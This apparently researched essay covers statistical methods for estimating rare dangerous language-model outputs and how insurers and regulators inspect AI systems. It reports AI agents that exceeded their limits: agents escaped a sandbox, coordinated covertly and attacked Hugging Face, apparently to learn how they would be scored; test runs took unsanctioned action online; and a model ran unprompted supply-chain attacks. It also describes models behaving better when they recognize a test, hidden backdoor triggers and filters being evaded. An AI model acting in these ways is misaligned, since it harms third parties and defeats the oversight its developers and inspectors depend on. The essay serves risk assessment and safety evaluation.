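Suppose the chance p of a dangerous response is one in ten million per query. The chance of seeing at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 tests, this is about 0.1%, so the tests will almost certainly find nothing. Over a day of ten million queries, the chance is about 63%. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That would allow up to 3,000 dangerous responses a day.

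Users send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion queries a day, a rate of one dangerous response per ten million queries would produce about 100 dangerous responses daily.

### Importance sampling

Random testing fails because the dangerous response rarely occurs. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which the response is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a dangerous response to it counts as p(x)/q(x) responses instead of one.

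For example, suppose each prompt is two words, each drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and only "quartz ledger" triggers the response. Its probability is one in a million, so 10,000 random prompts have a 99% chance of missing it. Suppose the tester instead makes "quartz" the first word in a tenth of the prompts and, independently, "ledger" the second word in a tenth. The pair then comes up about 100 times in 10,000 prompts, and each occurrence counts as 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true probability.

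The tester has to discover which words to favour. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients, which estimate how much the model's score for the target response would rise if a particular token stood in a particular position. The program draws a batch of prompts, measures the gradients, makes the helpful tokens more likely and repeats the process. The new probability of token x in position i is proportional to

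pᵢ(x) · e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is the token's average estimated effect and T controls how strongly the program favours helpful tokens.

This method adjusts each position separately, so it can miss a response that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The second method takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes high-scoring prompts come up more often, in known proportions.

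Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a second pair of words, which the tester has not discovered, triggers the response just as often as "quartz ledger". The true probability is then two in a million. Under the altered distribution, the second pair has only a 0.8% chance of appearing among the 10,000 prompts. The estimate is about 60 times the true value if the pair appears and about half the true value if it doesn't. A tester who runs the procedure once will therefore nearly always underestimate the probability.

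### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the response. In their main method of this kind, they record the model's final activations on n ordinary prompts. They split each set of activations into a, which is how far it points in a chosen direction that favours the response, and b, which is everything else. They then combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial sets of activations, and count how many would make the model give the response.

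Suppose the response requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one prompt in 10,000. Among 65,536 prompts, each will occur about six or seven times, but the two will probably never occur together. If they are independent, they occur together once in 100 million prompts, and about 43 of the 4.3 billion artificial combinations will produce the response. But Wu and Hilton chose the two parts only to be uncorrelated, which does not guarantee independence. If unusual values of a and b tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

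A simpler method, used for comparison, measures the gap between the target token's score and the highest score on ordinary prompts. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how often the gap should shrink to zero.

The researchers tested all four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The response they looked for was a particular token being ranked first by the model. The prompts were random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, including English words, Spanish text and Python code. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution on each model. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

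Both kinds of importance sampling did better than recombining activations, which did better than fitting a bell curve. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same guess for every token. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the one that adjusts each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

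Extrapolation could still be useful where searching for an input is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can in practice find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A backdoor with a secret password also makes the search very hard, but extrapolation may fail too if the activations on ordinary prompts contain no sign of the backdoor.

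The experiment is far from any danger an inspector would care about. Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could just block it. Wu and Hilton point out that the condition C can be more complicated. If the rare response is buggy code, for example, C could be that GPT-4 finds a bug when asked to check the code. GPT-4's mistakes would then affect the estimate.

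### Splitting a rare event into stages

A probability of one in ten million is also the product of seven probabilities of one in ten. Multilevel splitting uses this fact to estimate a rare event in stages. If s measures how close an input comes to producing the response, and the thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on rise to the level L_K at which the response occurs, then

Pr(s ≥ L_K) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

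Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to activations. They fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts and draw many artificial activations from it. The score s is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, which is usually negative at first. The program sets a threshold for s, discards the activations that score below it and copies the rest. It then moves the copies in small random steps that keep them above the threshold and plausible under the fitted distribution. It raises the threshold and repeats until the target token leads, then multiplies the fractions that survived each stage.

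They used Wu and Hilton's models and prompts, but changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which makes sense if a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gives zero because it finds no example of the response. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real danger.

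Parulekar and Liu replaced this score with

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from p to p̂.

The small number ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite. A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. At α = 1.5, the formula penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is Wu and Hilton's score. For any α, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate.

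The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. A tester therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before choosing a method.

The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the standard error is 48%. An artificial set of activations also may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu call their method "not a formal safety-certification method", which is fair even for these tiny models.

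### Calculating without samples

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to calculate such probabilities without running any inputs. For example, if a single node computes max(0, x), where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A tester who instead averaged the node's outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

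In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this calculation to networks with several layers. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer changes the average and spread of the activations and how the activations vary together. More accurate versions also track how far the distribution of activations departs from a bell curve. The effect of each layer's weighted sums is easy to calculate, but the step that replaces negative numbers with zero requires an approximation.

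They tested it on networks with 256 nodes per layer and an output that rarely exceeded a threshold. Using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs, it had a typical error under 30%, even for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Random sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have estimated such probabilities as zero.

These networks were untrained and had random weights. The method does not account for the structure that training gives the weights. It also requires inputs that follow a distribution with a known formula, which prompts do not. Trained networks therefore remain an open problem. The researchers conjecture, in what they call a bold claim, that reasoning about a network's weights can always match sampling if one also knows how training produced them.

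### Different answers to the same prompt

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the prompt was random and the model always chose its most likely token. A deployed model usually samples its answers, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the dangerous response. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

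To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. This made harmful answers more common, and they corrected for the change with importance sampling. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

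In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights, training it to produce the rare event more often while staying close to the original. They tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. That margin is wide, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly not have included the event at all.

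Both methods need an altered model, but in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. While the model generates many answers, they shift computation towards the unfinished answers whose activations suggest the rare event is more likely.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat both the prompts and the model's answers as random. They call the chance that a particular query produces the rare response its elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will be.

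Let Q(n) be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10^−4). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.67 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top query in 100,000. The most dangerous query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce the response about once in 60 attempts, although the worst query in a test of 1,000 produced it only about once in 10,000.

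Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. In their main experiment, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

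In most of these experiments, the response was one fixed sentence of instructions, because a program can calculate its probability without sampling. A smaller experiment used sampled answers and tested whether the method could predict if at least one query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its answers. The predictions were correct 75% of the time. None of the forecasts covered a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test. A real deployment may be millions of times as large, and a pattern fitted to ten points could stop holding long before that scale.

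### Which inputs will come

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, but small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of their requests in 25 ways without trying to get around the tested model's safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and a 19% chance for the worst rewording, about 200,000 times as high. Probabilities as small as one in a million are hard to check, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates readily produced harmful answers.

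How often a rare response occurs also depends on who is using the model, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate the probability of a safety violation for a given fraction of hostile users. They adapt a form of multilevel splitting that structural engineers have used for more than twenty years to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. When at least one user in 1,000 was hostile, their estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. They had to recalibrate the method with labelled examples before using it on a different kind of attack.

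A calculation shows how much the fraction of hostile queries matters. Suppose a model receives ten million queries a day, and an ordinary query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous response, while a hostile query has a one-in-100 chance.

| Share of hostile queries | Chance per query | Expected dangerous responses per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million | 0.11 |
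| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The model is the same in every row, so an insurer who wanted to know the expected number of harmful responses would need to forecast how the model will be used as well as test it. The expected number also depends on what counts as harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a separate failure probability, and so a separate number of expected incidents, for each definition of failure.

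A crack's length, in contrast, can be measured without knowing tomorrow's load. But the length arguably isn't a risk either, because the chance that a cracked boiler will burst depends on how hard its owner runs it. An inspector who passes a boiler would then also be relying on an input distribution, but can usually take for granted that the pressure will stay within the permitted limit.

The reply is right about risk, but engineers can measure a boiler's strength separately from its use. To calculate the chance of a burst, they multiply the chance of each pressure by the chance that the boiler bursts at that pressure, then add the results. They can get a good estimate of the chance of bursting at every pressure from the steel's thickness and a formula for stress. If the owner later changes how the boiler is run, an engineer can redo the calculation for the new pressures without measuring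 the steel again. The owner can also fit a safety valve to limit the pressure.

For a language model, the sum is over prompts, and the second factor is a separate probability for each prompt. No known measurement of the weights gives these probabilities, and the rewording experiment shows that the probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to the probability for another with the same meaning. An estimate for one input distribution therefore usually has to be redone for another.

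An estimate made on one distribution of prompts carries over to another only in a limited way. If no prompt becomes more than k times as likely, the probability of the dangerous response rises by at most a factor of k. For example, a probability of one in a billion would rise to at most one in a million if no prompt became more than 1,000 times as likely. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a deliberately broad distribution that gives every possible input some chance of appearing, to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

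But an attacker who has found one bad prompt can send it every time. If the broad distribution made all 10^100 possible 20-token prompts equally likely, each would have a probability of 10^−100. To rule out even one bad prompt, a tester would have to show that the chance of the dangerous response was below 10^−100. The rarest events in these experiments on language models had probabilities of about 10^−9.

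## What inspections of AI systems examine for insurers and governments

Insurers and governments have begun to inspect AI systems, although nobody can yet identify dangerous responses from a model's weights or reliably measure how often a very rare one occurs. Many of the systems they inspect are AI agents, in which a language model uses software tools for tasks such as issuing refunds. Inspectors can examine an agent's responses, the model's internals, the devices around the model or the company's procedures.

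| What the inspector examines | Example | State or response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Sending 1,000 prompts and grading the answers | Response |
| The model's internals | Comparing its weights with a trusted model's, or probing its activations | Weights are a state; activations are part of a response |
| Surrounding devices: filters, permissions, logs, shutdown | Reading a list of permissions, or sending a filter a forbidden request | The settings are a state; what the device does with a request is a response |
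| Procedures | Reading an emergency plan, or running a drill | The plan is a state; what the staff do in an emergency is a response |

An AI system's state is easier to check than its responses to inputs. For example, an inspector can read an agent's list of permissions to see whether it may access the payroll, without sending any prompts. But the list matters only if the software enforces it, and the inspector has to test that.

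### A standard written by an insurer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, sells insurance for AI agents and in 2025 launched a standard for them called AIUC-1. CompliancePoint, a consultancy that helps companies comply with such standards, lists 49 requirements in its guide *What is AIUC-1*. About 27 call for technical controls such as input filters, access limits and logs, another 15 call for policies, plans, reviews or records, and seven call for tests of how the system responds. A few could fit in two of these groups. None calls for examining the model's weights or activations. The closest is a requirement to keep documents on major systems, including interpretability reports.

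The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests at least every three months. Testers look for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts and unauthorized use of tools. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's staff look for gaps in the customer's controls, help to close them and then run the tests themselves. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Schellman was the first firm authorized to do these audits. BSI, the British standards company, audits governance, policies and operational controls for the same certificate.

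Such tests can find common failures. If an agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests correctly, then by the 3/n rule its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it handles 100,000 similar requests before the next quarterly test, it could still fail on 300 of them. Quarterly testing also suits a standby device better than an agent, because a company can replace the agent's model the day after a test. AIUC-1 requires internal testing before deployment and a written list of the changes that need approval, so the insurer relies on the company's procedures between outside tests.

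In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects mainly to the incentives. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The company under inspection chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify, so a buyer may be using an uncertified one. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That should make them careful about failures common enough to produce claims, but less careful about failures so rare that years may pass without one.

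### What Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler cover

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. The customer and the insurer agree on an error rate or level of accuracy for a particular use, and the policy pays if the model does worse, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Munich Re covers a product only if it passes a technical examination, according to the company's *De-Risking AI Ventures*.

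An error rate describes responses to a particular mix of inputs, and the mix can change. A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) separates two ways in which this happens. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers, their joint distribution is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes, so the model receives a different mix of inputs. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input no longer has the same correct answer.

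Suppose a lender's model mispredicts repayment for 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the lender starts advertising to small businesses and the self-employed share rises to four in ten, the error rate becomes 5.2%. An insurance policy that pays out when the error rate exceeds 4% would now pay, although the model has not changed. In a recession, more borrowers of both kinds might default, which would be concept drift.

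The insurer can handle this kind of risk because the errors are frequent enough to count. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity events. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* gives the limit as $50 million and reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Such an audit gives little information about a response that occurs once in ten million queries.

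Hartford Steam Boiler, which passed the Brockton boiler in 1904, is now called HSB and belongs to Munich Re. In March 2026 it announced liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI. The insurance covers injuries, property damage and harm from advertising, such as libel or breach of copyright. In one of HSB's examples, a shop uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the customer's home floods. HSB sells the cover through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies.

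HSB mentions no inspection of the customer's AI in its announcement or on its page for the product. A century ago, boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspections. But a shop that uses another company's chatbot has no weights to show an inspector, and inspectors sent to each shop would repeatedly test the same few models.

### What insurers exclude

Other insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS cites a news report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI losses but said it had no plans to do so.

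The wording of an exclusion can apply to far more than failures of AI. W. R. Berkley, another insurer, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It would not need to establish whether an AI system had caused the harm, or even whether the customer had one. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping AI insurable.

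Policies written for AI also have limits. Some cover only a model that the customer has declared, and only when it is used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. An inspector can check both conditions without judging how the model will respond. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that exclusion would apply to almost every language model, since even the developers cannot explain in detail why a model gave a particular answer.

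A newer approach defines the insured event by what an agent had permission to do. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the cyber insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy from January 1, 2027 that covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. After a loss, an investigator could compare the agent's logs with its permissions. This makes a claim easier to settle but does not help the insurer predict how many claims there will be.

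### Whether insurers can observe the risk

CSIS argues that insurers are withdrawing mainly because they don't know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether the safeguards it claims to have exist. As a result, customers with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, and a customer may take less care once it has cover. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge both the same price, which may drive the careful ones away.

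The CSIS paper relies partly on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which found that generative AI fails three of nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of the three concern the largest possible loss and the customer knowing more about the risk than the insurer. The paper describes the third inconsistently, as the frequency of losses in one passage and the average size of losses in another. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market also suggests that customers know more than insurers, since it found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI.

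CSIS recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the research. That funding is a reason to be more cautious about the recommendation than about the claim that insurers lack information, which is supported largely by evidence from other sources.

Cristian Trout is more hopeful about what insurers could learn. The test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers could do more good where companies manage the risk badly without them, for instance because competition leaves little time for safety. How much good they actually do depends on the customer, the type of risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers make the most effort when they sell a few large policies for catastrophic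 risks. They make little effort when they sell many small policies, because examining each customer costs too much. HSB's cover for small businesses fits that pattern.

Trout's favourite precedent in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000 years. Trout considers the insurers' estimate right to within an order of magnitude, even though they had very little data.

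Trout argues that data is easier to get on AI than on reactors, because testers can cheaply put a live AI system under stress but can't do that to a reactor. He thinks the greater difficulty is how fast the technology changes. Insurers would therefore have to monitor customers continuously, as some cyber insurers have begun to do by scanning their networks instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

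Trout works for AIUC, which sells the kind of inspection he recommends, though he did the research before joining and without its funding. His comparison with reactors is sound for failures that turn up in a few thousand tests. For rarer failures, the low cost of testing does not help much. Engineers can break a serious reactor accident down into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, estimate the likelihood of each separately and combine the results, but they cannot do this for language models.

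CSIS and Trout also treat two somewhat different kinds of ignorance as if one remedy would work for both. A customer knows which model it runs and whether it has installed a filter, and a verifier can pass that on to the insurer. CSIS compares the customer to a building owner, who will always know more about the wiring than the fire insurer does. But if nobody has found the trigger for a rare response, the customer and the verifier don't know about it either. Trout comes closer to this problem when he distinguishes known unknowns, which insurers have priced fairly well, from unknown unknowns, which have caught them unprepared, as the September 11 attacks did in 2001. He recommends working through imagined disasters in advance, so that insurers at least know what they are unsure about.

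Some scholars doubt that insurers will make companies safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded from their study of cyber insurance that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking few searching questions about security. Trout accepts that much of this was true in the past but points to the newer scanning as a sign of improvement. He argues that even a crude premium based on a company's size would make it more expensive to run AI on a large scale. Such a premium would not reward a company for making the model itself safer.

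### What governments can look at

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that won't let its AI systems be inspected, but a government can order the company to allow inspection. Current laws and proposals differ greatly in how much of a system they let inspectors see.

| Scheme | What an inspector can see | Force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | The model, through a programming interface or other technical means, and source code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
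| Illinois SB 315 | What the developer's own auditor examines, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | State law |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing by itself; it concerns the enrolment and oversight of AI auditors | Rules for auditors |
| Great American AI Act | Unredacted materials, subject to protection for trade secrets | Draft federal law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
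| White House accord | What a company shows its external auditor | Voluntary |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the five. They apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, and took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law or if the model may pose a risk across the Union.

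Those experts can use a programming interface to send prompts and read answers, which is a black-box test. Source code would reveal less about a model's behaviour than its weights, because the behaviour depends mostly on the weights. The law does not mention weights, but "other technical means" could include them. How deep an inspection goes will therefore depend on what the Commission asks for and whether its experts can use it.

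Illinois and New York require developers of the most advanced models to have outside audits. CSIS objects that auditors in both states need no licence, that no rules keep them independent of the developer and that their findings have no legal effect. California's AB 1405 focuses on the auditors, with a public register. The register can help a buyer find out who an auditor is, but a listed auditor still needs a contract or another law to get access to a model.

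The federal draft would combine access with licensing. A large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage and be verified again every six months. A government centre for AI standards could order additional audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that developers would shop around for a lenient one. CSIS replies that the government would license the verifiers and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they inspect. These rules remove some conflicts, but a verifier who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

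On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who is refused access to a model's weights has no law to rely on. The accord mainly covers procedures, and a company could have excellent procedures and still have a model with a trigger that none of them has detected.

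### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards to test their ability to hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents found a flaw in the software meant to contain them.

Nobody had known of the flaw, so any checks OpenAI had made of the environment had not revealed it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

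The 1,200 agents had a hacking task and no safeguards, and they had found a way to communicate. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what they would do together. A tester who left the safeguards on might also have seen nothing wrong, and would then have been right to report that agents with safeguards behaved well in that test.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. CSIS writes that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which examined their behaviour and reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test would be scored. The motive matters to an inspector because it affects which other tasks might bring out the same conduct. Agents could search for answers only where answers exist, but almost every task used to train or test a model is scored in some way.

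Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Rajiv Dattani, a founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board. This is no reason to doubt METR's account, but AI inspection is a small field, and readers should know of the connection.

Agents have behaved this way in more than one test. CSIS reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, described unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic models. That rate, about 8%, applies to AISI's tasks and not to everyday use.

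Insurance coverage for such an attack depends on whose policy it is. A typical cyber policy would cover the victim whether the intruder was a person or a program, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), published in December by Stewarts, a law firm that handles insurance disputes. The company that ran the agents would find it harder to claim, because its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, and that act may be hard to identify if the staff had set up an ordinary test.

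### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

In September 2026 AISI published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out, unprompted, a complete supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with something the victim gets from others, such as a piece of software. The attacks took place in a simulation, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous hacking, were off.

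The 29.2% rate therefore applies only to this version of the model, with these tools and tasks, in a simulated network without those filters. If the filters stopped half of the attacks, the rate would fall to 14.6%, or to 2.9% if they stopped nine in ten. The test cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. A high score for the filters on ordinary hacking requests would not settle this either, because nobody requested the attack in AISI's runs, and a filter that screened users' prompts might have had nothing to block. A monitor would have had to recognize the attack from the model's actions.

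Testing without the filters was still sensible because it showed what could happen if a filter fails or somebody runs the model without one. The results can also be used to compare the two models, provided that both had the same tasks and tools. An insurer, however, needs a figure for the product that customers use, so it would have to repeat the test with the filters on.

The simulation may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, as Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may also attack more freely if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

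### Inspecting the devices instead of the model

If an inspector can't find every dangerous response, it seems reasonable to inspect the devices that limit the damage, as boiler inspectors did when they checked safety valves. Such a device can block a harmful action whatever prompt led to it, and an inspector can test it on demand.

Suppose an agent issues refunds, and the payment system rejects any refund above $500. An inspector can request $499.99, $500 and $500.01 to check the limit. The test is convincing because the payment system only compares the amount with the limit, so the customer's message doesn't affect the result. The inspector doesn't need to know which of countless possible messages might persuade the agent to request a $10,000 refund.

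But the agent could issue 100 refunds of $499, a total of $49,900, and the limit would allow every one. The device works as its designer intended, and the tester who tried three amounts did not think of this sequence. A daily limit would prevent it, unless somebody found a way to open several accounts. Devices also receive inputs that nobody has tested, and a designer must anticipate the harm to set the right limit.

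Filters are much harder to test than limits on amounts, because they have to judge text. Many are neural networks themselves. Suppose a model gives 1,000 dangerous answers, 900 in familiar forms and 100 in forms that the filter's makers never considered. The filter catches 99% of the familiar ones and 20% of the others. A tester who used only familiar examples would expect about 10 of the 1,000 to get through, but 89 would, 9 of them familiar and 80 unfamiliar. The unusual prompts that the model's safety training missed may well be the ones the filter misses, since the same company often builds both from similar examples.

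The usual calculation for a standby device assumes that the need for it does not depend on whether it is broken. A fire, for example, is no more likely to start in a room because the alarm there is faulty. This assumption fails when a program searches for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they looked for a way around their containment and found one that nobody had tested. An inspector who tries 1,000 ordinary actions against such a barrier learns little about how well it will hold against a program like that.

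Logs and shutdown switches avoid part of this problem because they can work without detecting a dangerous prompt. An inspector can perform a harmless action and check that it appears in the log, or order a shutdown and measure how long the agents take to stop. But somebody still has to read the log and decide to order a shutdown. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the company found out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

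Devices are still the most useful thing to inspect when the harm requires a particular action that a simple mechanism can prevent. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, however it responds. The case for inspecting devices is weaker when the words themselves cause the harm, such as advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine, because only another judgment about the words can stop them. It is also weaker for a capable agent with broad access to a computer network, which has too many routes to harm to check one by one.

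### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have prepared such cases for decades. The developer has to state what could go wrong and why it won't, and an inspector examines the reasoning as well as the evidence.

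The timing of an inspection matters as much as the document. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so an inspection just before a product's release could have come too late. A model also changes during training, so a case that was sound one month may not describe the model the next. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, since a general rule would also hold back its competitors.

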